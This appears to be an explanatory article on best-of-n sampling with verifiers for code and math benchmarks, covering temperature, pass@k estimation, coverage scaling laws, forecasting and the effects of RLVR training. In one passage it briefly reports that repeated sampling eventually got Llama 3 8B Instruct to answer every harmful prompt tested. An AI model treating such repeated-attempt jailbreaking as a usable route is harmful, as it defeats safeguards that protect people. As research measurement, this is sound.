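# Best-of-n sampling with exact verifiers on code and math benchmarks

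## Background: drawing many answers and checking them

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model. The model attempts the same problem n times, a separate procedure called a verifier scores each attempt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Many kinds of procedure can serve as the verifier, such as a vote among the attempts, a second model that estimates quality, or a program that checks the result. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) notes that the method appeals to practitioners because it leaves the original model unchanged and uses extra computation only when answering.

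On math and programming benchmarks, the verifier is often a simple program that returns pass or fail, and its results are far more reliable than a model's evaluation of its own work. This makes the benchmarks a good place to study the general question of how strictly a system should follow a score when selecting an answer.

### Why one question gets many answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random from them. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) sets out the standard rule, which divides every score by T before the conversion, so that a token with score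 s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. At T = 0 the model always picks the top token, so it should write the same answer every time.

Commercial services can return different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that computers round when they add, the rounding depends on the order of the additions, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. Best-of-n deliberately varies its answers by using a positive temperature, because one unusual token early in an answer can lead the rest of it to follow a different approach.

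The best temperature depends on how many attempts the system can make. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public code. A version with 679 million parameters did best at T = 0.2 with one attempt and at T = 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when there are many because only one has to be right. Temperature can also affect whether a model solves a hard problem at all. Wu and colleagues drew 1,024 attempts at a competition question about counting the zeros of a function, and the model solved it twice at T = 0.7 but never at T = 0.9.

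"Base model" here means a language model together with its prompt and temperature, before any selection. Its single-sample success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a given problem is correct. The attempts are independent, so p is the same for each.

### Best-of-n on one small problem

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. One problem is to write a function that takes a non-empty list of integers and returns the sum of all the odd elements in even positions (Python counts positions from zero). The description includes three worked examples: the list [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12, a list of five 3s should give 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] should give 0. For the 12-billion-parameter Codex, p on this problem was 0.17, or about one attempt in six. It was 0.9 on an easier problem, adding 1 to every element of a list, and 0.005 on a harder one, undoing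 a simple scrambling of a string.

Best-of-n with n = 4 might run as follows. The four programs are invented, but they contain the sort of slip one would expect.

1. The system sends the same description to the base model four times and collects four programs.
2. It runs each program on the three examples and compares the outputs with the expected ones.
3. It returns the program that gets all three right.

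| What the program adds up | [5, 8, 7, 1] | [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | [30, 13, 24, 321] | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every odd element, in any position | 13 | 15 | 334 | fail |
| Every element in an even position, odd or not | 12 | 9 | 54 | fail |
| Odd elements in even positions, counting from one | 1 | 6 | 334 | fail |
| Odd elements in even positions, counting from zero | 12 | 9 | 0 | pass |

The program that doesn't check for oddness gets two of the three examples right. If the description had stopped at two examples, two programs would have passed, and the system would have had to choose between them without knowing which was correct. Even with all three examples, a program that wrongly skipped negative numbers would pass, because none of the examples contains one.

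### What each verifier establishes

The simplest verifier checks whether the final answer in a worked solution matches an answer key. Researchers use it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on a harder set called MATH. A match establishes only that the answer is right, not how the model arrived at it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), who created GSM8K, labelled solutions this way in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning are labelled correct.

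The number of flawed solutions that pass the check depends on how many answers the system draws. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, read 105 solutions that a small Llama model had written to GSM8K problems and that matched the answer key. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them. Six reached the right number by faulty reasoning, and the other three belonged to a problem whose key was wrong. A larger Llama model matched the key on every other problem in the sample, but never on that one in 10,000 attempts. The problem was worse when Wu and colleagues went from 1,024 to 13,312 attempts per question on AIME 2025, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model began to match the key on questions it had never solved before, but when they had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with reference solutions, it rejected all the new matches. GPT-5 can make mistakes, but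 its verdict is plausible because a program printing random numbers in that range would hit any given answer about thirteen times in 13,312 tries.

A test suite checks a program by running it on stored inputs and comparing each output with a stored expected output. The program passes only if every output matches, usually within a time limit. A pass shows that the program behaves correctly on those inputs, but its correctness on all other inputs is only inferred, and real test suites pass incorrect programs often enough to matter.

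A proof checker takes a theorem written in a formal language, such as Lean 4, and a candidate proof in the same language. It checks that every step follows by the rules of the logic and returns either acceptance or an error. Acceptance establishes the theorem for every case it covers, which no finite list of tests can do. But if somebody formalised the original problem wrongly, a valid proof proves the wrong statement, and the checker cannot detect this. Brown and colleagues used 130 problems from MATH that already had Lean versions, so problems from the same source can be checked with either an answer key or a proof checker, though the two give very different guarantees.

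An exact verifier returns pass or fail and is never wrong about whether an answer meets the task's definition of correct. Whether a verifier is exact therefore depends on the task. An answer matcher with a correct key is exact if the task is to produce the right number, but not if it is to produce a valid derivation. A proof checker is exact for the formal statement it is given. Test suites only approximate exact verifiers, though some do so well.

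### Tests for choosing and tests for scoring

Benchmark results also depend on whether the system may use the verifier before it answers. Anyone can install Lean, run it on a hundred candidate proofs and submit one that it accepts. Anyone who has the problem can also check candidate answers against the examples in its statement. A system with the answer key would not need to draw many answers, but normally only the grader has access to the key or to a hidden test suite.

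Programming contests give competitors example tests but mark their programs on hidden ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest problem called Backspace, which asks whether a typist could turn one string into another by pressing the backspace key in place of some of the letters. Its only example test has four pairs of strings, each with a yes-or-no answer, so a program that answered by tossing a coin would pass it one time in sixteen. In the test portion of CodeContests, the benchmark that Li and colleagues assembled from such problems, each problem has on average 1.7 example tests and roughly 200 hidden tests.

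The system may use the open tests, or selection tests, to choose its answer. The reserved tests, or scoring tests, determine whether that answer counts. Li and colleagues reflect this distinction in their main measure, n@k, which is the share of problems solved when the system draws k attempts but may submit only n of them. They allowed ten submissions, which the system had to choose using only what a human competitor could see. They also report pass@k, which lets the system submit all k attempts, and they call it an upper bound.

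Chen and colleagues also interpret pass@k as the result of having an oracle that already has the unit tests pick the best of k attempts. They add that a tool that completes code as a programmer types has no such tests.

Brown and colleagues list CodeContests alongside Lean among the tasks that come with an automatic verifier, and for both they treat the share of problems with at least one passing attempt as the success rate. This is reasonable for Lean. For CodeContests, it assumes a selector with access to the scoring tests, which they hide from the model and which a contestant would not have. (They do say that the checker is an oracle for GSM8K and MATH.) The CodeContests figure is a sound measure of how a perfect selector would perform, but a system that has to choose without the scoring tests will probably do worse.

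### Coverage and precision

Brown and colleagues give names to the two things that have to go right. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct; it is the same quantity as pass@k. Precision, in their usage, is how often the system can pick out a correct attempt from the collection. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the relation as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct attempt exists) × P(the system selects it, given that it exists)

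More sampling raises the first factor. When the system can use an exact verifier for selection, the second factor equals 1 and success equals coverage. Otherwise, success falls below coverage, and the gap can be large. Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts per HumanEval problem from a further-trained version of Codex, which solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. Selecting attempts with the unit tests solved 77.5%, while selecting the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token under the model solved 44.5%. Selection without the tests therefore gained 6.8 percentage points over a single attempt, compared with 39.8 points with them.

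A better selector can recover more of the gain available from drawing many answers. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in which hidden tests decide whether a proposed repair counts. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. Their selector had no access to the hidden tests. It used model calls to reject weak candidates and compare the survivors in pairs, and it reached 76.4%, a little over three quarters of the available gain. They also prove that such a recovery is not guaranteed. However many attempts are correct, the attempts themselves may carry no information about which ones are correct. Drawing more of them then does not help, and the information has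 to come from another source, such as a test, a proof checker or a reviewer with relevant knowledge.

### Hard and soft selection

Best-of-n as described so far uses hard selection, which means it always returns an attempt with the top score. Attempts often tie for the top score when the only scores are pass and fail, and returning any of the tied attempts is still hard selection. Soft selection is any rule that sometimes returns a lower-scoring attempt in order to stay closer to what the base model would have written unaided. For example, a rule could rank the attempts and pick at random from the better half. With the four programs above, it would return the correct one half the time and a faulty one otherwise.

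Choosing among high-scoring answers instead of always taking the top one makes sense only if the scores can be wrong. Hard selection returns the answer the verifier scores highest, so if the verifier overrates certain mistakes, drawing enough answers will turn them up. Cobbe and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a model to estimate whether a GSM8K solution was correct and returned the solution with the highest estimate. Accuracy improved as they raised the number of candidates to 400 and then began to fall, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Iyengar derives the general result that, as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of hard selection approaches the share of correct attempts at the very top of the score range, however good the verifier is at lower scores. If many of the top-scoring attempts are wrong, choosing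 from a wider range of good scores can produce more correct answers than always choosing the maximum.

This argument doesn't apply with an exact verifier, because every attempt that passes is correct and there are no errors among the top-scoring attempts to avoid. A soft rule that returns a failing attempt when a passing one was available fails a problem it could have solved. Soft selection would therefore need some other benefit to justify the lost accuracy.

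## How the chance of a correct answer grows with the number of samples

When the verifier is exact, best-of-n solves a problem as long as at least one of the n attempts is correct. The chance of that depends only on n and on p, the single-sample success rate. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and because the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

P(at least one of n attempts is correct) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

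Codex has a 0.17 probability of solving the problem about odd elements in even positions on a single attempt, so the chance of at least one correct answer is 53% with four attempts and 84% with ten. On the string-unscrambling problem, where the probability per attempt is 0.005, the chance is 39% with a hundred attempts and 99% with a thousand.

Each extra attempt helps less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. If each attempt independently has probability p of being correct, the nth attempt adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the chance of success. At p = 0.17, the first attempt adds 17 percentage points, the second 14 and the tenth about 3.

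A system could also keep sampling until an answer passes. Let m be the average number of attempts this takes. The system always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p that attempt fails and it has to start again, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. That is about 6 attempts for the easier problem and 200 for the harder one. The actual number varies a lot around this average. For the harder problem, there is a 37% chance that the first 200 attempts all fail.

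### Estimating coverage from a finite sample

Nobody knows p exactly. Researchers draw N attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate the chance of success with k attempts from those two numbers. The obvious method is to put c/N in place of p, which gives 1 − (1 − c/N)^k. Chen and colleagues used a different formula, which has since become standard:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator is the number of possible sets of k attempts from the N, and the numerator is the number of those sets that contain only wrong attempts. The formula therefore gives the share of sets with at least one correct attempt. Averaging this share over all the problems in a benchmark gives the estimated coverage.

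Suppose 3 of 100 attempts are correct and k is 10. The ratio simplifies to (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98), or 0.727, so the estimate is 27.3%. The plug-in method gives 26.3%.

The plug-in figure is lower because it amounts to drawing from the 100 attempts with replacement, so the same attempt can come up twice, and a repeat can't help. Any k different attempts from the 100 are a sample of k independent attempts, so the share of such sets that contain a correct answer is an unbiased estimate, meaning it is right on average whatever p is.

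An error of one point hardly matters, but the error grows when p is small and k is close to N. With p = 0.005 and N and k both equal to 100, the plug-in estimate averages 27% when the true chance is 39%. Chen and colleagues' formula averages 39%, though on a single problem it returns either 0% or 100%, depending on whether any attempt succeeded. Averaging out that noise takes many problems. The formula also requires k to be no larger than N, since 1,000 attempts can't be chosen from 100.

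An unbiased curve can still be imprecise, and a reader who chooses the number of samples after looking at the whole curve needs all of it to be accurate at once. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, worked out how many answers this takes for a measure closely related to coverage, the accuracy of the top-scored answer among k. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark across academic subjects, 6,400 answers give an unbiased estimate for every k up to 64. Guaranteeing the whole curve to within about 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes 192,000 answers under a conventional fixed design, while their own design needed 79,133.

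### Why whole benchmarks improve slowly

The chance that a given problem remains unsolved falls exponentially, because each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. The unsolved share of a whole benchmark falls much more slowly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the attempts that Brown and colleagues had collected from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 MATH problems. Individual problems followed the exponential, but across the whole set the negative logarithm of coverage fell only as a power of k, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by the same factor. This quantity is close to the unsolved share once that share is small.

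Their explanation is that many problems have p close to zero. An invented benchmark with four equal groups of problems shows the effect:

| Attempts per problem | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 18.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 9.5% | 68.2% |
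| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 90.8% |

A group of problems that each have probability p of being solved in one attempt goes quickly from mostly unsolved to almost fully solved once the number of attempts reaches about 1/p. The overall benchmark score rises more slowly because p varies between groups, so they reach this point at different numbers of attempts.

Real benchmarks have a continuous spread of difficulty, and a common way to model it is the Beta(α, β) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A smaller α puts more problems near p = 0. The unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution, which is exactly B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) derives what happens when k is large:

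unsolved share ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Only k^(−α) changes with the number of attempts.

If p follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, its average is one third, but 10% of the problems have p below 0.01 and 1% have p below 0.0001. The formula for the unsolved share becomes 0.886/√k, which gives about 8.9% at k = 100 (the exact figure is 8.8%) and 0.9% at k = 10,000. A hundred times as many attempts therefore cuts the unsolved share by a factor of ten. If every problem had p equal to one third, ten attempts would leave only 1.7% unsolved, and a hundred would leave practically none.

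After k attempts, most of the problems still unsolved have p below about 1/k. In this example, such problems make up 1/√k of the benchmark, which explains the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the power law k^(−b) appears if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). The rest of the distribution doesn't affect the exponent.

The success rate on a benchmark without a tail of very hard problems should therefore rise faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from a different kind of task, repeated attempts to get Llama 3 8B Instruct to answer harmful prompts. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, and the overall success rate rose faster than a power law. They also suggest that power laws are so common on published benchmarks because designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty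 and because researchers are more interested in results that show a clean pattern. If they are right, the exponent depends on the choice of problems as well as the model.

A problem with p above zero takes 1/p attempts on average, which is finite, but because of the hard tail, the average of 1/p over the whole distribution is infinite if α is below 1. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) say in *More Bang for the Buck* that this is the more common case, citing earlier measurements by Noam Levi. If a system then works through a long list of problems and stays on each one until it is solved, the number of problems it solves grows only as the total number of attempts raised to the power α. With α = 0.5, four times as many attempts solve twice as many problems. They show that it is better to try each problem once, remove the ones that pass, and send the failures to the back of the queue, because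 a problem that has failed several times is probably hard and the next attempt is better used on another.

When K, the number of attempts, is large, changes in coverage depend mostly on problems the model rarely solves, so a change to the base model can raise its average accuracy but lower its coverage. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* that a small change in p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, changes the chance of success in K attempts by about K(1 − p)^(K−1) times as much. With 100 attempts, raising p from 0.005 to 0.006 adds almost 6 percentage points, while raising it from 0.17 to 0.27 adds nothing measurable. When they trained a small Qwen model to imitate a stronger one, its single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose by 7.8 points, but its coverage at 1,024 attempts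 fell by 16.7 points.

### The exponentiated power law and the log-linear middle

Brown and colleagues had fitted a formula to their coverage curves before anyone had explained their shape. They borrowed it from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which had used a power law to relate the average logarithm of the pass rate on coding problems to training compute. Brown and colleagues applied the same form to the number of samples:

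coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

The curve rises towards 100% when a and b are both negative. At k = 1 the formula gives exp(a), so a sets the starting point, and b sets how quickly the curve climbs. For illustration, a = −2 and b = −0.3 give coverage of 14% with one attempt, 37% with ten, 61% with a hundred, 78% with a thousand and 88% with ten thousand. Once coverage is high, the unsolved share is approximately −a × k^b, which is the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues explain.

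Brown and colleagues also say the growth of coverage is often "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of percentage points. This can be true only in the middle of a curve. In the table above, coverage rises by about 25 points from 10 to 100 attempts and again from 100 to 1,000, but it cannot keep doing so, because at 90.8% fewer than 10 points remain. Plotted against the logarithm of k, the exponentiated power law is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 37% coverage. Its slope stays within a fifth of the maximum between roughly 20% and 60% coverage, so a straight line fits well there, but the same line extended far enough would exceed 100%.

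The S-curves for models of the same family on the same task had similar slopes and differed mainly in horizontal position. On a logarithmic axis, a horizontal shift multiplies the number of attempts by a constant. If a weaker model needs ten times as many attempts as a stronger one to reach 20% coverage, it also needs about ten times as many to reach 50%. This would happen, for example, if the weaker model's p were a tenth of the stronger model's on every hard problem.

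The formula fits some curves better than others. Brown and colleagues say that their curves are less exact than the scaling laws for training. The difference is most striking on MiniF2F-MATH, whose problems have Lean versions, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearly departs from the formula. When b is below zero, the formula also approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, so it cannot describe a benchmark that contains problems the model will never solve. Fitting the formula's two parameters to the early part of a curve does not show whether such problems exist.

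### Predicting large-k coverage from few samples

Running ten thousand attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to run a few dozen and forecast the rest. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why fitting a line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes works badly. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve can also follow a different trend from the later part. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. The 0.9/k term is larger up to about 37 attempts, and a forecast based on it alone would put the unsolved share at 0.09% after 1,000 attempts. The true share would be 1.3%, about fifteen times as high, because the second term, which comes from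 a few very hard problems, falls much more slowly.

The regression they criticise often predicted coverage above 100%. They attribute the method to Brown and colleagues, among others, but their equation for it treats coverage itself as a power of k. The exponentiated form with a negative a cannot exceed 100%, so this failure doesn't count against it.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed forecasting from the distribution of p instead of from the curve. Because N attempts are too few to measure a p much below 1/N, their method counts the problems in that range and fits a distribution that puts the right share of problems there. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, the method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line. Kazdan and colleagues found that the method's binning of success rates puts too many problems near zero, so its forecasts of coverage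 are too low.

They instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, and they spend extra attempts on the problems with the fewest successes so far. They tested this on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests for testing safeguards), comparing forecasts of coverage for up to 1,000 attempts with coverage computed from 10,000 real attempts. Their forecasts were the closest to the real values across models and datasets. However, they guarantee only that the method finds the best-fitting Beta distribution as the data grow, and the real spread of difficulty may not follow a Beta distribution.

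A good deal depends on that assumption, according to Singh and Singh (2026) in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. Suppose every problem in one benchmark has p = 0.5, while in another benchmark half the problems have p = 1 and half have p = 0. With one attempt per problem, both show 50% success, and adding more problems of the same kind can't distinguish them. With ten attempts per problem, coverage is 99.9% on the first and still 50% on the second. Singh and Singh prove that the same ambiguity exists for any number of attempts per problem. N attempts per problem determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^N, but coverage at k depends on the averages up to p^k. For k above N, different distributions can therefore fit the data perfectly but give different coverage, except in special cases where the data allow only one distribution.

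To see how much this matters in practice, they used the 10,000 attempts per problem published by Brown and colleagues to work out how well an evaluator could estimate the share of problems left unsolved after 1,000 attempts from only 16 attempts per problem, given an unlimited supply of similar problems. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the highest estimate consistent with the data was over 2,600 times the lowest. For the 8B model, it was 183 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for both models narrowed to about 3%, so a modest increase in attempts per problem can remove most of the ambiguity.

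The Beta fit did worst on GSM8K. The 70B model solved all but one of the problems more than 20% of the time, and it solved the exception 13 times in 10,000. That problem accounts for essentially all of the unsolved share at 1,000 attempts. The Beta forecast understated this share by a factor of at least 85, presumably because a smooth distribution fitted to 126 easy problems assigns almost no probability to a single hard one. In the three other cases that Singh and Singh examined, the forecast overstated the unsolved share, but by much less.

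Forecasting is hardest when every attempt at a problem has failed. This is common with few attempts. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that eight attempts at a problem with p = 0.01 all fail 92.3% of the time. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved none of 87 of the 140 problems on CodeContests. If p were 0.0003 on one of those problems, all 10,000 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time. Another 10,000 would probably solve such a problem, but no number would solve one with p = 0.

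Singh and Singh give simple limits on how many problems can remain unsolved as attempts increase. If a share q of problems is unsolved after N attempts, the unsolved share after a larger number k is at most q, because more attempts never undo a success. It is at least q^(k/N), the value if all the problems were equally hard. On CodeContests q is 62%. Taking that figure at face value, the unsolved share after 100,000 attempts could be anywhere from about 1% to 62%. A forecast within that range depends largely on the assumed distribution of problem difficulty, so Singh and Singh recommend reporting it separately from coverage measured directly, at k no larger than N. Extending the direct measurements to larger k requires more attempts per problem, since adding problems only makes them more precise.

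## Measured coverage on math and code benchmarks

Brown and colleagues collected much of the data behind the curves above by measuring coverage across many tasks, models and numbers of attempts. They used 128 problems from GSM8K, 128 from MATH, 130 MATH problems with Lean versions, 140 problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real software issues that each require changes to a single file. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem on the first four benchmarks. They stopped at 250 per issue on SWE-bench Lite because each attempt takes more compute, with the model searching and editing a repository over many turns through a framework called Moatless Tools. They released the math and contest attempts as a dataset, *Monkey Business*, which leaves out the GSM8K problem with the wrong answer key.

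### Results with up to 10,000 attempts

Coverage rose with the number of attempts for almost every model and task. These are some of the largest gains:

| Model | Benchmark | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1 attempt) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1 attempt) | 57% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100 attempts) | 98.44% (10,000) |
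| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1 attempt) | 56% (250) |

The coverage of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, grew more than 300-fold, but only to 7.1%, or ten of 140 problems. Llama reached 98.44%, missing two of 128 problems. GPT-4o beat the Llama and DeepSeek models on all five benchmarks when each model had one attempt, but they all overtook GPT-4o's single-attempt score when given enough attempts.

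Pythia on CodeContests was the exception. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and none of them solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. They suggest this is because Pythia's training data contained less code. The type of verifier probably matters too. A program is very unlikely to pass a couple of hundred contest tests by luck, but Pythia-160M gets credit on MATH whenever its final answer matches the key, and many MATH answers are small whole numbers that a weak model can guess. The manual check of reasoning described earlier covered Llama on GSM8K, so it doesn't show how much of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH is real problem-solving.

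The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is what DeepSeek's attempts would achieve with a perfect selector, because Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the scoring tests. It is not directly comparable with the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had to submit one repair without seeing those tests.

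### Cheap attempts against expensive ones

Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, using Moatless Tools with each model:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

Five cheap attempts solved more issues than one expensive attempt, for less than a third of the price. However, the 29.62% again depends on using the scoring tests to find the right repair. Picking one of the five at random would solve about 15.9%, the same as a single attempt. Without the scoring tests, a selector would have to recover 59% of the difference between 15.9% and 29.62% to match GPT-4o, and 79% to match Claude. The selector that Sunkaraneni and colleagues built for a newer model on SWE-bench Verified recovered 78%, so a saving is plausible,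 but the selector's own model calls would reduce it.

The price advantage also shrinks as the number of attempts grows. At $0.0072 per attempt, 250 attempts at each of the 300 issues cost $540, more than ten times the cost of one attempt per issue with Claude.

For the Llama models, Brown and colleagues compared computation instead of price. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far. A token from the 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes almost nine times as much computation as one from the 8-billion-parameter model, and 100 attempts by the larger model require about as much as 875 by the smaller one. With the same amount of computation, the smaller model always had higher coverage on MATH, GSM8K and the Lean problems, while the larger model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

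They don't explain the difference, but the formula for coverage suggests a reason. Suppose the larger model has p = 0.02 on some problem, which gives it an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. With its 875 attempts, the smaller model has a 99% chance if its p is 0.005, but only a 58% chance if its p is 0.001. On hard problems, the smaller model has higher coverage when its success rate per attempt is more than about a ninth of the larger model's. Its rate is presumably above that threshold on most MATH problems and below it on most contest problems.

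Longer solutions could widen the gap between the two models' success rates. If the smaller model gets each step right 90% of the time and the larger model 95%, the smaller model's chance of getting every step right is about 60% of the larger model's for ten steps and about a ninth for forty. Contest programs may require more correct steps than MATH solutions do.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that operation counts are only a rough guide to cost. A server can process a prompt once for many attempts and generate those attempts in large batches, so they cost less than the same number of separate chatbot requests.

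### Temperature, prompts and correlated failures

Repeated sampling only helps if the attempts differ. Brown and colleagues relied entirely on temperature to vary them, using 0.5 for the Lean proofs, 0.6 for GSM8K, MATH and CodeContests, and 1.6 for SWE-bench Lite. They chose 1.6 after trying four settings between 1.0 and 1.8 on 50 issues from the benchmark itself, which may have slightly inflated the result.

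Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a pretrained model performed worse at temperatures above 1.0 because its text became less coherent. A version with further training was much less sensitive to temperature.

Varying the prompt is another way to make attempts differ. Brown and colleagues used the same prompt, including the same worked examples, for every attempt at a problem, so a prompt that led the model to misread the problem would affect all 10,000 attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success with one prompt and no chance with another, and nobody knows which prompt is better. A hundred attempts with one prompt chosen at random would solve the problem 43% of the time, while fifty attempts with each prompt would solve it 64% of the time.

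The first plan does worse because its attempts are correlated. They all share one prompt, so a bad prompt makes every attempt more likely to fail. In general, if a single attempt fails with probability a under one prompt and b under the other, m attempts with each prompt all fail with probability a^m × b^m. If all 2m attempts instead share one prompt chosen at random, they all fail with probability (a^(2m) + b^(2m))/2, which is never smaller. AlphaCode, the contest-programming system covered in the next section, similarly varies its prompts by attaching different descriptive tags to different attempts.

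Brown and colleagues also suggest showing the model its earlier attempts or the verifier's feedback on them. Each attempt would then depend on the ones before it, so the formula for independent attempts would no longer give the coverage. They expect feedback to improve the solutions but note that each attempt would take more compute.

### Using the verifier in training

A developer can also use a verifier to train the model through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at each training problem, often eight, and the verifier marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The "base model" in RLVR papers is the model before this training, and "original model" means the same thing here.

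In a common version called GRPO, each attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

RLVR usually makes a single attempt much more accurate. But Yue and colleagues found that, for most of the models they tested, it did not increase the number of problems a model could solve in many attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. With a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a set of quantitative science and math problems, the original scored about 9 points higher at 128 attempts.

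They also followed one training run of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and measured coverage on 821 competition problems from Omni-MATH that they had kept out of training:

| Training steps | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss in coverage came later. The early loss was small and varied with the training algorithm and the benchmark. Three of the six algorithms tested ended slightly above the original model at 256 attempts on these problems, and on an easier benchmark GRPO was one point above the original model at step 150.

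The table also shows how much a verifier helps at inference time. After 450 training steps, the model solves 28.3% of problems in one attempt, while the original model covers 69.1% with 256 attempts and an answer key to select a correct one. Training recovers only a small part of the gain from using a verifier, but it helps in the many situations without an answer key.

The two columns can move in opposite directions only if training makes the model worse at some problems. Ge and colleagues prove that on any problem, a higher p raises the chance of success for every number of attempts. Suppose training raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 on half the problems in a benchmark and lowers it from 0.01 to 0.001 on the other half. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 15.5% to 30%, but coverage at 256 attempts falls from 96% to 61%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern on Minerva, where training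 left more problems with success rates near 100% and more at zero.

On the AIME 2024 competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a trained model failed to solve four of the 23 problems that its original version had solved, and solved one that the original had not. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same general result for two smaller Qwen models, whose accuracy improved but whose coverage at large k did not.

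Less varied output explains only part of the loss in coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the original model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the original's.

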